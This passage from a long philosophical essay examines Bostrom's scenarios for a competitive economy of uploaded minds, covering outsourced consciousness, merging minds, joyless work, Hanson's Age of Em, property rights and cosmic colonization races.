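Fading also becomes much less strange, because the lawyer can notice the change. The person in the neuron experiment could not, which is why fading seemed absurd there. The lawyer may report that she no longer works sums out and that the answers simply arrive, as a person with a calculator might. She has lost a small piece of her mental life, but she is not deluded about anything. Chalmers's argument does not rule out this happening ten times. And if one arithmetic module serves a million clients,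 there may be no separate system that corresponds to the lawyer's original brain.

So functionalism doesn't settle whether such a market would be conscious. Bostrom suggests an answer by comparing large complexes to corporations and nation states. We generally assume that these have no experiences beyond those of their members, and we dissolve them without regret when they no longer help anyone. We also don't think a surgeon harms anyone by removing a small piece of brain tissue that causes epilepsy, if the rest of the brain then works better. A colony of modules might be like the corporation, and each module like the removed tissue.

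The comparison with a corporation is imperfect because people in a corporation communicate slowly, mostly in words. Sotala and Valpola note that cutting the connections between a brain's hemispheres produces two independent minds, which suggests that dense connections help many parts form one mind. Bostrom's case against human-sized minds relies on such high-capacity links between modules. A colony with these links resembles a brain more than a company, and might itself have a mind. An outcome without consciousness is more likely if modules exchange only brief questions and answers, as the arithmetic module does.

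If the biological theorists are right, outsourcing removes no consciousness, because the lawyer already lost hers when she uploaded. In *ems evolve* (2017), a reply to Bostrom's essay and to his later image of a Disneyland without children, the blogger Peter McCluskey distinguishes such a loss in one step from a loss spread over a million small steps, which worries him more. If someone gives up a millionth of what she cares about to double everything else, the trade looks excellent every time she makes it. McCluskey already used a GPS device to navigate, and expected to hand his blog writing to an AI next.

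He finds a little consolation in the last step, when an upload has only one valued feature left. She would see what she was about to lose and would have little selfish reason to give it up. This consolation seems weak, since by then an executive module that never had the feature may be making her decisions.

### Does consciousness do useful work?

An engineer who replaces a conscious process with a more efficient one has to reproduce the work the original did. Competition will preserve consciousness where it is part of the only efficient way to do some valuable job, and remove it where an unconscious process can do the job with fewer resources. If consciousness has no effects, it will survive or disappear along with the processes that produce it.

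Researchers have not settled which of these is right. In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, the introduction to a collection of papers, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) say that consciousness research has not yet fully engaged with the question of what problem consciousness evolved to solve. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* describes theories on which consciousness is unnecessary for most behaviour, or is a by-product of large brains. It adopts the opposite view as a working hypothesis because that view leads to testable predictions, but acknowledges that there is no definitive answer.

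*Phenomenal consciousness*, by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2025), offers the evidence most favourable to Bostrom. In blindsight, people with damage to the brain's visual area say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet when asked to guess they can often locate objects there. Humphrey takes this as a model of how most animal species process information, without any felt experience. If he is right, evolution has produced unconscious cognition on a huge scale, and engineers could presumably do the same. But Humphrey also argues that having a conscious self brings an animal crucial psychological benefits. An arithmetic module may not need a self, because someone else maintains and directs it, while an animal has to look after itself over a lifetime.

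Other proposals tie consciousness to particular kinds of work. *What is consciousness and what it is for* lists flexible attention, handling new situations and weighing options by how they feel. On these accounts, routine modules could work without experience, but the modules that make difficult decisions might need it. Consciousness would then shrink to a few executive modules but not disappear, unless engineers found another way to handle new situations. A fast-changing economy would keep creating such situations, so there might be plenty of work for these modules.

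*The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) argues that experience lets an organism act for reasons of its own. Evolution has shaped how all organisms behave, but those for whom experiences are worth having can also pursue them even when this endangers their survival. This could be useful in a creature that has to set its own goals, but it looks like a defect in a module for hire, because a customer wants the module to serve her goals rather than its own. If the paper is right, the market may select against the trait that makes experience valuable.

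Even if biologists establish what consciousness does for animals, they will have shown only that it was a good solution for brains made of neurons that had to evolve from earlier brains. In Bostrom's scenario, minds no longer have to be built from neurons or evolve from earlier brains.

### Could anyone detect the loss?

Chalmers remarks that we have no "consciousness meter", and recent attempts to assess AI systems show how far we are from having one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that researchers have to calibrate behavioural tests against known cases, but no AI has been confirmed to be conscious. It adds that current language models may already partly meet a strictly behavioural definition of consciousness.

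Researchers have therefore turned to what happens inside the systems. Butlin and colleagues list the properties that matter under each of several scientific theories of consciousness, then check whether an AI has them. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that this method assumes the right computations are enough for consciousness, and that biological theories would rule out current AI systems regardless of the results. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined a range of theories, including ones that disagree with each other, into a single estimate. It found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and that it was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in simpler AI systems.

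Using a human laboratory test on machines creates further problems. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) examines a test that looks for two distinct states in a set of responses. The paper applied the human version unchanged to simulated language-model data that varied by degrees. At the setting with the widest spread of thresholds, the test wrongly reported two states 651 times in 1,000. The test also concerns only access, roughly whether information is available for thinking and reporting, so even a correct result would not establish felt experience.

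At first, it would be easier to judge whether an upload is conscious than whether a language model is. Her software models real neurons, so researchers could use tests designed for human brains and compare her with the person she came from. Each module she bought would make both methods less reliable, because it would not have to work like any part of a brain.

Her own testimony would also become less reliable. Once a language module puts her thoughts into words, it may keep describing joys and pains as clients expect, whether or not she still has them. Chalmers predicts that people will accept partial uploads as conscious when they see friends and relatives behaving normally after the procedure. If he is right that exact copies are conscious, those people will be correct. But a heavily outsourced friend might behave just as normally, and they would probably conclude that she is conscious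 too.

McCluskey suspects that many people wouldn't look very hard. He compares them to people who once feared that cameras would steal their souls, but lost interest in the danger when cameras became useful. He also says that if the valued quality can't be observed, we will never know whether we have lost it.

Many experts seem to think that a mind need not have a human design to be conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, a 25 percent chance that they would exist by 2034 and a 70 percent chance by 2100. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 82 percent rejected or leaned against the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 3 percent accepted or leaned towards it. These opinions are about AI systems, not markets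 of modules, but they give no reason to assume that complexes unlike human minds must be unconscious.

### What if minds merge?

Sotala and Valpola describe a future in which minds join together and the boundaries between them disappear. If two people, Albert and Bob, are both running on one computer, connecting a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's might be no different in principle from connecting two of Albert's own. They also imagine a standard interface that people would have to learn once, like a language, and could then use to exchange images, memories and abstract ideas with strangers. This is similar to the standardization Bostrom describes, except that the standard connects whole minds.

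In Sotala and Valpola's account, different areas of the brain hold competing interpretations of what is going on, and each area influences the competition in its neighbours. An interpretation that wins support across the whole network becomes the one that the person is aware of and remembers. They argue that an exocortex, a part added to the brain, would become part of a unified mind if it followed the same rules and had enough connections with the brain for each to influence the competition in the other. On this theory, a module that only returns answers would remain outside the mind because it takes no part in the competition.

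Minds might refuse to merge for many reasons. Two supporters of communism might discover, after merging, that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. People have secrets, including some that others have entrusted to them. An enemy could create a deliberately flawed mind and send it to join a rival group. These are transaction costs in Coase's sense, and most also apply to a lawyer who lets an executive module scan her goals.

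Selection may favour the uploads most willing to merge, and that willingness could spread quickly if it raised earnings. Sotala and Valpola compare merged minds to bacteria, which readily exchange genes and would gain nothing from preserving a strict genetic identity. A group that accepted any useful memory might similarly outperform one that protected its members' individuality. Sotala and Valpola doubt that laws restricting merging would have much effect if the advantages were large and enforcement was difficult.

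Merging could therefore end individual people without ending experience. The mind that remembers being both Albert and Bob may be a new person, both of them, or neither, depending on one's theory of identity, but it can still enjoy things. Bostrom's worst case happens only if selection favours thin connections between specialized parts over the dense connections that would unite them. Neither paper shows which would be more profitable.

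### Would an unconscious society matter?

When Bostrom's essay reached the SL4 mailing list in October 2004, the list's readers were already arguing about whether a mind could do without experience. Wilson thought subjective experience was inefficient because the brain has little access to its own workings. In his opinion, evolution had made up for this with crude shortcuts, including the sensation of being a single self with a will. He thought a mind that could inspect itself completely would not need them and would reach its goals with less computation.

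Replying to an earlier message of Wilson's, Jeff Medina argued that minds would gain nothing by removing experience, since blind people are no more competitive than sighted ones. He also wondered whether anyone could remove it from a sufficiently intelligent mind that reflects on itself. The comparison with blindness is weak, because a blind person lacks visual information as well as visual experience, while a module that uses few resources might keep the information without the experience. His second doubt is more serious, because Wilson himself said that perfect reasoners would be more aware than humans of what was going on in their minds. On theories that identify consciousness with awareness of one's own mental states, such reasoners would be more conscious than we are.

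McCluskey took part in the same discussion, 13 years before his blog post, and had trouble seeing the problem. He argued that when our goals conflict, we discard the least important one. Wilson answered that people are not so consistent. He said that giving up subjectivity would mean moving all of one's goals into a new kind of mind, and something important might be lost in the process. The original person might not know how to recognize it, and the improved version might not report that it was missing.

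Sebastian Hagen questioned Bostrom's moral verdict, asking what right we had to declare a society morally insignificant when we understood neither that society nor objective morality, if that exists. Wilson replied that possible futures are in competition and that people have to decide which one they want. Wilson's reply explains why we have to make a judgement, but it doesn't show that Bostrom's is correct.

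Bostrom thinks most of us would value an alien complex as large as a human brain only if we thought it capable of conscious experience. Chalmers also regards experience as central to what gives our lives meaning and value. Someone who believes that welfare means getting what you want, even if you feel nothing, could disagree. On that view, a colony of unconscious modules with its own goals might do well or badly, and a universe full of successful colonies would have some value. But that value would depend on goals that competition had selected, which might have little to do with anything the original uploads cared about.

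Medina rejected the idea that sentient beings care only about other sentient beings. That is surely right, since people also care about forests, cathedrals and mathematical proofs. But the uninhabited society would have no sentient beings left to care about such things.

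## Could minds stay conscious and still lose what makes life good?

In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", uploads remain conscious, but competition has removed the activities they used to enjoy for their own sake. His examples are humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, scientific discovery, food, friendship, parenting and sport. People inherited a taste for such things because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help uploads. The fittest way of life might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", such as endless work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

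Suppose Hanson's contract lawyer runs for twelve hours a day, works for ten of them and plays the piano for two. Her fees for ten hours of work have to pay for twelve hours of computing. A copy who has lost interest in the piano can bill all twelve hours, so she can charge a sixth less per hour. At subsistence wages, that puts the pianist out of business unless playing makes her at least a fifth more productive while she works.

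Even pleasures that are economically useful could become rare. Children learn a great deal through play, and many parents enjoy raising them, but an upload economy needs to raise and train a good lawyer only once, because it can then copy that lawyer. If a million copies share one childhood, childhood makes up a tiny part of their combined lives.

### Could play survive as advertising?

Bostrom considers a hopeful reply. People did seemingly useless things like dancing and joking in the Pleistocene, long before modern wealth, and many animals put on displays too. One explanation is costly signalling. A peacock's tail is such a burden that only a fit bird can carry an extravagant one, so a peahen who prefers extravagant tails gets a fit mate. Miller (2001) argues in *Aesthetic fitness* that human artistic ability evolved in the same way, as evidence of good health, good brains and good genes.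 Uploads will also want to know things about one another that they can't see directly, so perhaps the lawyer will keep playing the piano because playing well impresses clients.

One of Bostrom's three answers is that many natural displays serve to attract mates, while uploads reproduce by copying. An investor deciding whether to pay for another copy of the lawyer doesn't need evidence about her genes. This answer is strongest if art evolved to attract mates, as Miller argues, and weaker if art mainly wins prestige, since uploads will still need allies and customers. Bostrom also quotes a passage that counts the Moon landings, which had nothing to do with mating, as a flamboyant display.

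Bostrom also argues that uploads may have less expensive ways to prove their qualities. A signal can be reliable if it costs too much to fake, even if it costs an honest person little. Suppose winning a client is worth 50 to any lawyer. A recital that costs a quick-minded lawyer 20 to prepare and a slow one 60 will tell them apart, because the slow one would lose money by giving it. An inspection that costs 1, and that the slow lawyer can't pass, also tells them apart and saves the quick one 19. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and Bostrom suggests that auditing firms might one day verify a client's qualities by direct inspection.

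The lawyer might hesitate to let an auditor into her mind, because anyone who can scan it might steal it. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a sealed computer that could help. Copies of two uploads enter it, one can show the other secret information, and only a single bit comes out. A client's copy could examine the lawyer's copy there and report only yes or no. Hanson expects uploads to show off less than we do, because they are poorer and know one another better, but he doesn't expect them to stop. Families of copies might pay a young member to do something impressive, so that many older copies could brag about it.

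Bostrom's remaining answer is that costly displays could survive without having any value in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. Fashion contests and gang violence are also costly signals. Future displays might resemble the nightingale's song or the toad's "monosyllabic croak".

He concedes that the hopeful possibility is hard to rule out, so his answers show only that we can't rely on it. The point about auditing seems the most damaging, because an upload is a mind that someone could inspect.

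### Would the most productive workers be happy?

An upload might give up every hobby and still enjoy her work immensely. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to judge whether she would by imagining how they would feel if they worked constantly and never saw their loved ones again. The digital equivalent of drugs or surgery could easily adjust an upload's mood, so we could infer little about how she felt from the conditions of her life. In an unregulated market, investors would choose whichever mood was most profitable for them.

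There are some reasons to expect them to choose happiness. In worldwide surveys, most people call themselves happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness has been useful to humans in most places and occupations, it may be useful to uploads too. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to the same chapter, adds that employers would probably select people who like working. Uploads would have no injuries or illnesses, and beautiful virtual surroundings could be fairly cheap. Bostrom writes that the upload economy "could be quite paradisiacal" if joyful eagerness is the best state of mind for most jobs.

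But moods that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit edited minds in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly as a signal, because a cheerful person seems healthy, popular and confident about the future. Similarly, Hanson has suggested that visible happiness partly serves to convince our associates that we care about their approval, a view Caplan quotes in *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, a post on his blog Bet On It. If so, our brains may be happier than our work requires, and an employer who can check the lawyer's reliability directly has less reason to keep her cheerful.

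Happy workers might also waste energy, or have creative ideas when their employer wants none. An anxious determination to avoid mistakes might be more profitable. Bostrom imagines a woman running on a steep treadmill who won't get a break until she dies, more than 49 years later. He doesn't predict this, but says we can't rule it out. He recommends keeping some way to intervene, and giving uploads a way to die if their lives become permanently worse than nothing.

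In his 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book, Caplan suggested that employers might motivate uploads by threatening them with hunger, pain or sudden death. They continued the argument in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, on Bet On It. Hanson said that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that pain does not motivate the few hundred most productive people in the world. Caplan answered that research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists were not, and they quickly built a bomb in fear of their lives. He added that slave owners who set high quotas often punished people for failing at things they could not do, but an employer with many copies of one person would know much more accurately what each copy could do.

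The Soviet example is weak evidence that fear works best, because we don't know how the same scientists would have performed without it. But Caplan is right that studies of free workers may not apply to uploads who can't leave. His argument could also undermine one of Hanson's reasons for expecting little slavery, that low wages leave slave owners hardly any profit. If terrified workers produced more than willing ones, owners could profit from the difference. Employers who could edit motivation would have less use for threats, but they might still choose fear if fearful minds did better work.

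### What does Hanson expect life to be like?

*The Age of Em* describes an upload economy in much more detail than Bostrom does. Hanson assumes that engineers can copy brains and make a limited set of useful tweaks, but don't understand brains well enough to reorganize them. This rules out Bostrom's market in mental modules, at least for a while. Most wages go to copies of about a thousand people, who are as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. The copies typically run at about a thousand times human speed, and most are near the age at which they work best, which Hanson puts at 50 or more subjective years.

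Once engineers have scanned a thousand competing workers and found a thousand useful tweaks, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of running an upload. An upload who earns four times her running costs can spend three-quarters of her income as she likes. A comment on a review at Bayesian Investor (2016) guesses that 10 percent above subsistence is typical, which would leave her only one-eleventh of her income to spend freely.

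Hanson's uploads work for perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. If they rest and sleep for the other twelve, the earnings from each hour of work must cover two hours of computing. Uploads can cut this cost by a factor of two or three by making "spurs", copies that start work at the beginning of the day and end or retire by its close, although the original learns nothing from what they do. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, often in tasks that last about an hour. He thinks uploads will see a spur's end as a part of their lives they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

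In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes an extreme version in which one upload goes on holiday every day. Each morning she makes a thousand copies of herself, who work for twenty-four hours and then cease to exist. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but at any moment 99.9 percent of these minds are working. This world seems much better when judged by what its inhabitants remember than by what they are doing.

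Hanson expects uploads to remain recognizably human. In his account, they fall in love, tell stories, practise religion and swear when under pressure at work. They spend their leisure in spectacular virtual worlds and need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain. He thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human ability completely, because brains are so complex, but they may become less interested in art, sex or parenting. He says most uploads think it is good to be what they are.

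Alexander doubts that they would stay so human. He expects uploads to suppress sexual desire "about ten minutes" after the new era begins. Employers could then give them simulated stimulants and take control of their brains' reward centres until they wanted to think only about their current task. Caplan reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone edits the uploads' minds. He argues that employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life, so ordinary human behaviour would be a poor guide to how uploads would behave.

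Hanson replied to Alexander in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that human habits evolved because they were useful, so people in a competitive economy would try to adapt them before discarding them. In his view, workers who take breaks get more done, whatever their motivation, and a wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. He also argued that people who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help them do. He added that Alexander, who combined a demanding job with writing long essays, was the sort of person employers in an upload economy would want to copy.

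This is a good reply for managers and surgeons with long careers, but it is less convincing for spurs, who do most of the work in Hanson's own forecast. The original can rest before she is copied, and a spur who exists for an hour has little time to build a relationship or benefit from office politics. The original may need a rich human life to produce good copies, but one original can supply thousands.

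### Where do Hanson and Bostrom disagree?

Much of the factual disagreement between Hanson and Bostrom comes from looking at different periods. Hanson's era lasts a year or two by the calendar, or one to two thousand years for an upload running a thousand times faster than a human. He offers no assurances about what follows. Bostrom asks where selection leads in the long run. Recognizably human uploads could come first and joyless ones later, so Hanson's forecast would contradict Bostrom's scenario only if minds remained too complex to redesign.

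Hanson and Bostrom also disagree about what we can learn about uploads from people today. Hanson models uploads on today's most productive people and says that productive people are happier. Bostrom thinks it is hazardous to extrapolate from the happiness of people today to minds that investors can edit.

Even in unedited minds, long working hours are poor evidence of a good life. In Fortune (2015), the psychologist Adrian Furnham distinguishes enthusiasts, who work because they want to, from addicts, who work because they feel they have to. He calls the happy, well-adjusted workaholic "rather rare". *The Economics of Workaholism* studies retirement using two American surveys and finds evidence consistent with work addiction among highly educated people with high incomes. An employer choosing whom to copy may not care which type she gets if both do equally good work.

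Copying could also remove whatever made the work satisfying. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested that workaholics work partly to rise above other people, which would be hard for someone with billions of near-identical copies. Employers might then prefer a person who enjoyed work less but did not mind being "nothing special".

Hanson and Bostrom disagree about value, and more evidence about uploads would not settle that disagreement. Hanson, who doesn't mind the repugnant conclusion, judges a world partly by how many creatures find their lives worth living. Bostrom also considers what else the same resources could have supported, so he could count trillions of barely worthwhile lives as a terrible loss if excellent lives had been possible.

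### Is this only a matter of taste?

Hanson points out that foragers often despised how farmers lived, and farmers often despised industrial life. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reproduces, he asks readers to see the upload era through its inhabitants' eyes before they disown their own descendants. He accepts that some readers may still reject that era, and says he can't confidently call them wrong.

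Alexander agrees that our ancestors would have been horrified by us, but replies that while his values may be "provincial and arbitrary", they are his and he will defend them. He also thinks that people who approve of all future values in advance usually imagine values only slightly more progressive than their own.

Selection makes the inhabitants' approval weak evidence that their world is good, and our own reactions are not entirely reliable either. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller describes "adaptive preference formation", in which people come to want the world they think most likely because it makes them feel secure. Someone convinced that the upload economy is coming might learn to like it for that reason. A better test is whether Bostrom's verdict holds under different accounts of what makes a life go well.

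Hedonists say only pleasure and pain matter. On this view, a worker who is delighted by the eighth decimal place has an excellent life, even if she has never heard a joke. Hedonists would consider her world impoverished only if its most profitable mood were much less pleasant than other moods the same computers could produce. That seems quite likely, since it would be a coincidence if the most profitable mood were also the most pleasant. But to avoid this loss, a hedonist might recommend machines that feel only bliss, and many people who would miss art and friendship would dislike that future just as much.

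If welfare means getting what you want, an upload who wants only to work, and has plenty of work, is doing well. To criticize her life, Bostrom would have to appeal to what she would want if she knew more, or to desires that someone removed. It therefore matters how she became so single-minded. If an employer deletes the lawyer's love of the piano, her earlier self has grounds for complaint. If an investor copies a colleague who never cared for music, nobody has lost a desire. The desire theory therefore supports a stronger objection to editing minds than to selecting them, although selection alone could produce a world without music.

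Bostrom gets the most direct support from objective-list theories, which say that things such as friendship, knowledge and play are good for us even if we don't want them. But on these theories, a world isn't bad merely because everyone in it works. Bostrom's own list includes scientific discovery, philosophy and literature, all of which people do for a living. A surgeon who loves her craft and her colleagues might find several of the listed goods at work. Caplan's review quotes Hanson's prediction that widespread automation will make most jobs at least modestly challenging mentally. If that is right, the upload world would have a narrower range of these goods than ours, but still many of them.

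Bostrom's darkest scenario depends on conscious minds doing work that is dull as well as constant. But dull, repetitive work is often the easiest to automate, so software that feels nothing may do much of it. Conscious uploads might then be left with the more interesting jobs, for as long as employers still needed conscious workers.

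## What does "outcompeted" mean, and would property rights be enough protection?

The piano-playing lawyer went out of business because she lived on her wages, and a subsistence wage leaves nothing for a piano. An upload who owned land or shares could use the income to pay for her evenings at the piano. Whether uploads like her could survive indefinitely depends partly on what "outcompeted" means.

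Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". Rivals might gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, until those agents run out of resources and die out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept falling.

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 10 percent a year. The fitness-maximizers reinvest everything. The eudaemonic group spends a tenth of its return on living well, so its wealth grows by only 9 percent a year. After 100 years it holds about 29 percent of the total, but it is about 5,500 times richer than at the start. After 1,000 years its share is about 0.01 percent.

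No real economy could grow like this for a thousand years. Even the eudaemonic group would have multiplied its wealth by more than 10^37, and nobody could have travelled more than a thousand light-years to find the matter and energy for this. If property is secure, the shares stop changing when growth stops, so the result depends on total growth, however long it takes. The eudaemonic group's share falls to 21 percent by the time the fitness-maximizers are a million times richer than they were at the start, and to less than 7 percent by the time they are a trillion times richer.

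### Is a shrinking share a disaster?

Bostrom says the outcome would be a disaster even if no eudaemonic agent ever lost anything, because it would be a "tremendous loss of opportunity". He compares the fitness-maximizers to a ravaging fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter which the eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. If the eudaemonic agents held only 0.01 percent of these resources, their share would presumably be small enough for the outcome to count as a whimper, although they might be richer than anyone alive today. If they held 29 percent, the loss would still be serious, but their share would hardly be a minuscule remnant.

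But Bostrom's answer works only if the fitness-maximizers use resources that the others would otherwise have had. If they build a factory that nobody else would have built, the eudaemonic group's share of all wealth falls but the group loses nothing, whereas it does lose something if they occupy a star it would have reached a year later. He accepts this elsewhere in the same paper, where he says that the goal is to maximize the total resources that eudaemonic agents possess, and that property-owning robots with no feelings could in theory help by making the total larger. A falling share is therefore a warning sign, but the harm depends on how much of their wealth the fitness-maximizers created and how much they claimed before others could.

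A falling share of wealth can also become an absolute loss of resources, even without theft. Suppose the supply of energy is fixed, its price rises in step with total wealth, and the eudaemonic group always spends the same fraction of its wealth on it. After 100 years the group is 5,500 times richer but can buy only 57 percent as much energy as at the start. After 1,000 years it can buy about 1/4,600 as much. An upload who owns shares and rents her computer may eventually be unable to pay for her existence, though one who owns her power station and computer avoids this problem.

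How bad the loss is also depends on how value increases with resources. If a billion galaxies are within reach, 0.01 percent of them is 100,000 galaxies. Someone who mainly wants a flourishing civilization to exist somewhere, with plenty of room and no foreseeable end, might be satisfied with that. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good would say that we had lost 99.99 percent of what was possible. Bostrom's point about lost opportunity will persuade the second person much more than the first.

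### Why not leave it to the market?

Bostrom favours taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. People who value a eudaemonic way of life can already spend their own money on it, and governments today see no special need to tax investment so that people will enjoy themselves more, so he asks why a society of uploads should be different. He gives three reasons for doubting that the market alone would protect eudaemonic agents.

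One risk to eudaemonic agents is that someone may take their property. Powerful fitness-maximizers could seize it in a coup or a series of small assaults, or they could persuade governments to pass laws that favour fitness-maximizers. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. His argument assumes that productive agents are also better at theft and lobbying, which seems likely if both depend on resources.

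Small losses matter much more in a stagnant economy than in a growing one. If the eudaemonic group loses 1 percent of its wealth each year to theft and unfair laws, its wealth still grows by almost 8 percent a year while returns are 10 percent. But if growth has ended and the group's income only covers its spending, the same 1 percent loss halves its wealth in 69 years and leaves less than a twenty-thousandth of it after 1,000 years. Legal protection that was good enough during a boom could therefore be too weak to prevent the group's extinction later.

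Even if nobody steals anything, the owners' preferences may change over generations. For a eudaemonic population to last, its members must either live forever with the same preferences or pass those preferences on undiluted. Suppose one agent in a thousand loses interest in living well in each generation of copies, nobody gains that interest, and the population otherwise replaces itself exactly. After 1,000 generations, 37 percent of the original type remain, and after 10,000, fewer than one in 20,000. Ten thousand human generations would take a few hundred thousand years, but uploads who copied themselves daily would get through as many in 27 years.

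Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly reliable, and backups in several places could make accidental death very rare. The greater danger is that an upload changes when she learns something or installs a new ability. He suggests a "safety pact", which lets people she trusts reverse a modification if they believe she would not have approved of the result beforehand. She could also appoint an unmodified copy of herself to oversee the change. This seems a good defence against sudden changes, but a weaker one against a long series of small changes, each of which her overseer might approve. She may also lose business to rivals who install upgrades without waiting for permission.

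Bostrom's remaining reason is that the long-term survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they help pay for it. Suppose a million people would each give 10 units of money to guarantee it, and a fund of 5 million would be enough. If everyone gave 5, everyone would be better off. But if one person's contribution raises the chance of success by only one in a million, her expected benefit is a hundred-thousandth of a unit. She and the others therefore spend their money on something else, and the eudaemonic type disappears.

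This problem affects the distant future much more than the present. A lawyer who plays the piano gets most of the benefit herself, so she has reason to play without a fund. A few very rich people who cared enough about the future could also pay the whole 5 million between them. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest where wealth is widely spread and most people care only a little about what happens after they are gone.

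### Who gets what nobody owns yet?

Even perfect property rights would protect only what people already own. Bostrom worries that fitness-maximizers would take most of the rest, and he refers to Hanson's model of space colonization for the details. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) tries to predict how colonists would behave after spreading for a very long time. Hanson was partly interested in why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, but the model also applies to our own descendants.

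In the model, colonists travel in "seeds" between "oases", such as stars. A seed lands, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to land becomes the owner. Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonies make their own decisions, that colonists' values either differ from the start or can change, and that the expansion has lasted long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

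The average number of successful seeds that a colony produces, if no other colonists get in their way, is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is what the colony has available to spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. If x is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and T is the time between them, the front advances at speed x/T. Hanson's result is that colonists at the front choose whatever makes x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more.

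To see why, suppose a colony has 1,000 units of resources for making seeds. Cautious seeds take 1 unit each and one in 100 arrives, so the colony founds ten new ones. Faster seeds take 2 units each and one in 500 arrives, so it founds only one. The cautious lineage multiplies while the faster one only replaces itself, but the faster one reaches each new oasis first. Any lineage at the front that founds more than one new colony from each existing one can trade some of that growth for speed. Eventually the lineages at the front have traded away all their surplus growth, and on average only one of the seeds sent from each oasis founds a new colony.

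Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up instead of building stable, long-lasting civilizations. Bostrom takes this to mean that eudaemonic agents might keep everything they own in the solar system and still lose almost everything outside it.

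Hanson acknowledges that his analysis barely covers slower waves of colonists with different values, who might settle what the first wave left behind. He also acknowledges that it leaves out coordination among colonies and gradual changes in the values of those left behind. In a later chapter, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that how our descendants behave at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, so the wildfire is a forecast of what happens if they don't coordinate strongly.

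It also needs many generations, because selection has to act repeatedly. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that Hanson's colonists make short hops, while a civilization might send probes directly to distant galaxies. That would take few generations and leave selection much less time to work.

People who spend early would not do much better under Sandberg's alternative. If two groups can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send a probe of the same mass to every destination its rival has chosen, and use its extra energy to get there first. In the simplest case it wins every destination, so a eudaemonic group with 29 percent of the wealth might get none of the distant galaxies. Secrecy would improve the poorer group's chances. So would an upper limit on the speed at which probes can survive collisions with dust, because extra energy would not help beyond that speed.

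### Could a war save some of them?

Bostrom then considers what would happen if property rights broke down completely and everyone fought over resources. He thinks the less efficient type would be less certain to die out than it would be among plants or animals competing for the same niche. Individuals of both types would form shifting alliances, so the war would probably not pit all the eudaemonic agents against all the fitness-maximizers.

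Suppose two coalitions have 49 and 48 percent of military strength, and a eudaemonic group has the other 3 percent. Either coalition can win with the group's help, so the group can demand protection in return. Among humans, the winner might break its promise once the war was over. More advanced minds might be able to scan one another and control their own motivation, so they could commit permanently to a promise and prove that they had. The eudaemonic agents who had chosen the winning side would then be safe forever.

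The eudaemonic agents would have more to bargain with if the war came early, because a group with 3 percent of all military strength may often be able to decide a war, but one with 0.01 percent hardly ever can. Even then, some would join the losing side. Bostrom also has to assume that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, which he admits is a considerable assumption. He calls the route a "detour" because a permanent alliance that has beaten all its rivals and can prevent new ones from arising is already a kind of singleton, and people could try to create one without fighting the war first.

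### Could eudaemonic agents wait?

In the example of the two groups, the eudaemonic group falls behind because it starts enjoying its wealth immediately. It could instead reinvest everything, as the fitness-maximizers do, and live well after growth ends. Each group would then finish with half of the wealth. If growth lasted a thousand years and the enjoyment lasted a million, the delay would take up only about 0.1% of the total time.

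Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, developed this idea in 2013 into a general argument for optimism. *Should we expect the future to be good* breaks the argument down into three premises and a conclusion. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack, whatever they eventually want to do with the resources. Animals cannot plan centuries ahead, so they evolved direct appetites for things that helped them spread. Their offspring also inherit their goals very imperfectly. If future minds can plan over long periods and create successors who share their values, neither limit applies. Selection will then favour those who care most about the long term, and Christiano sees no reason to expect them to be selfish or joyless.

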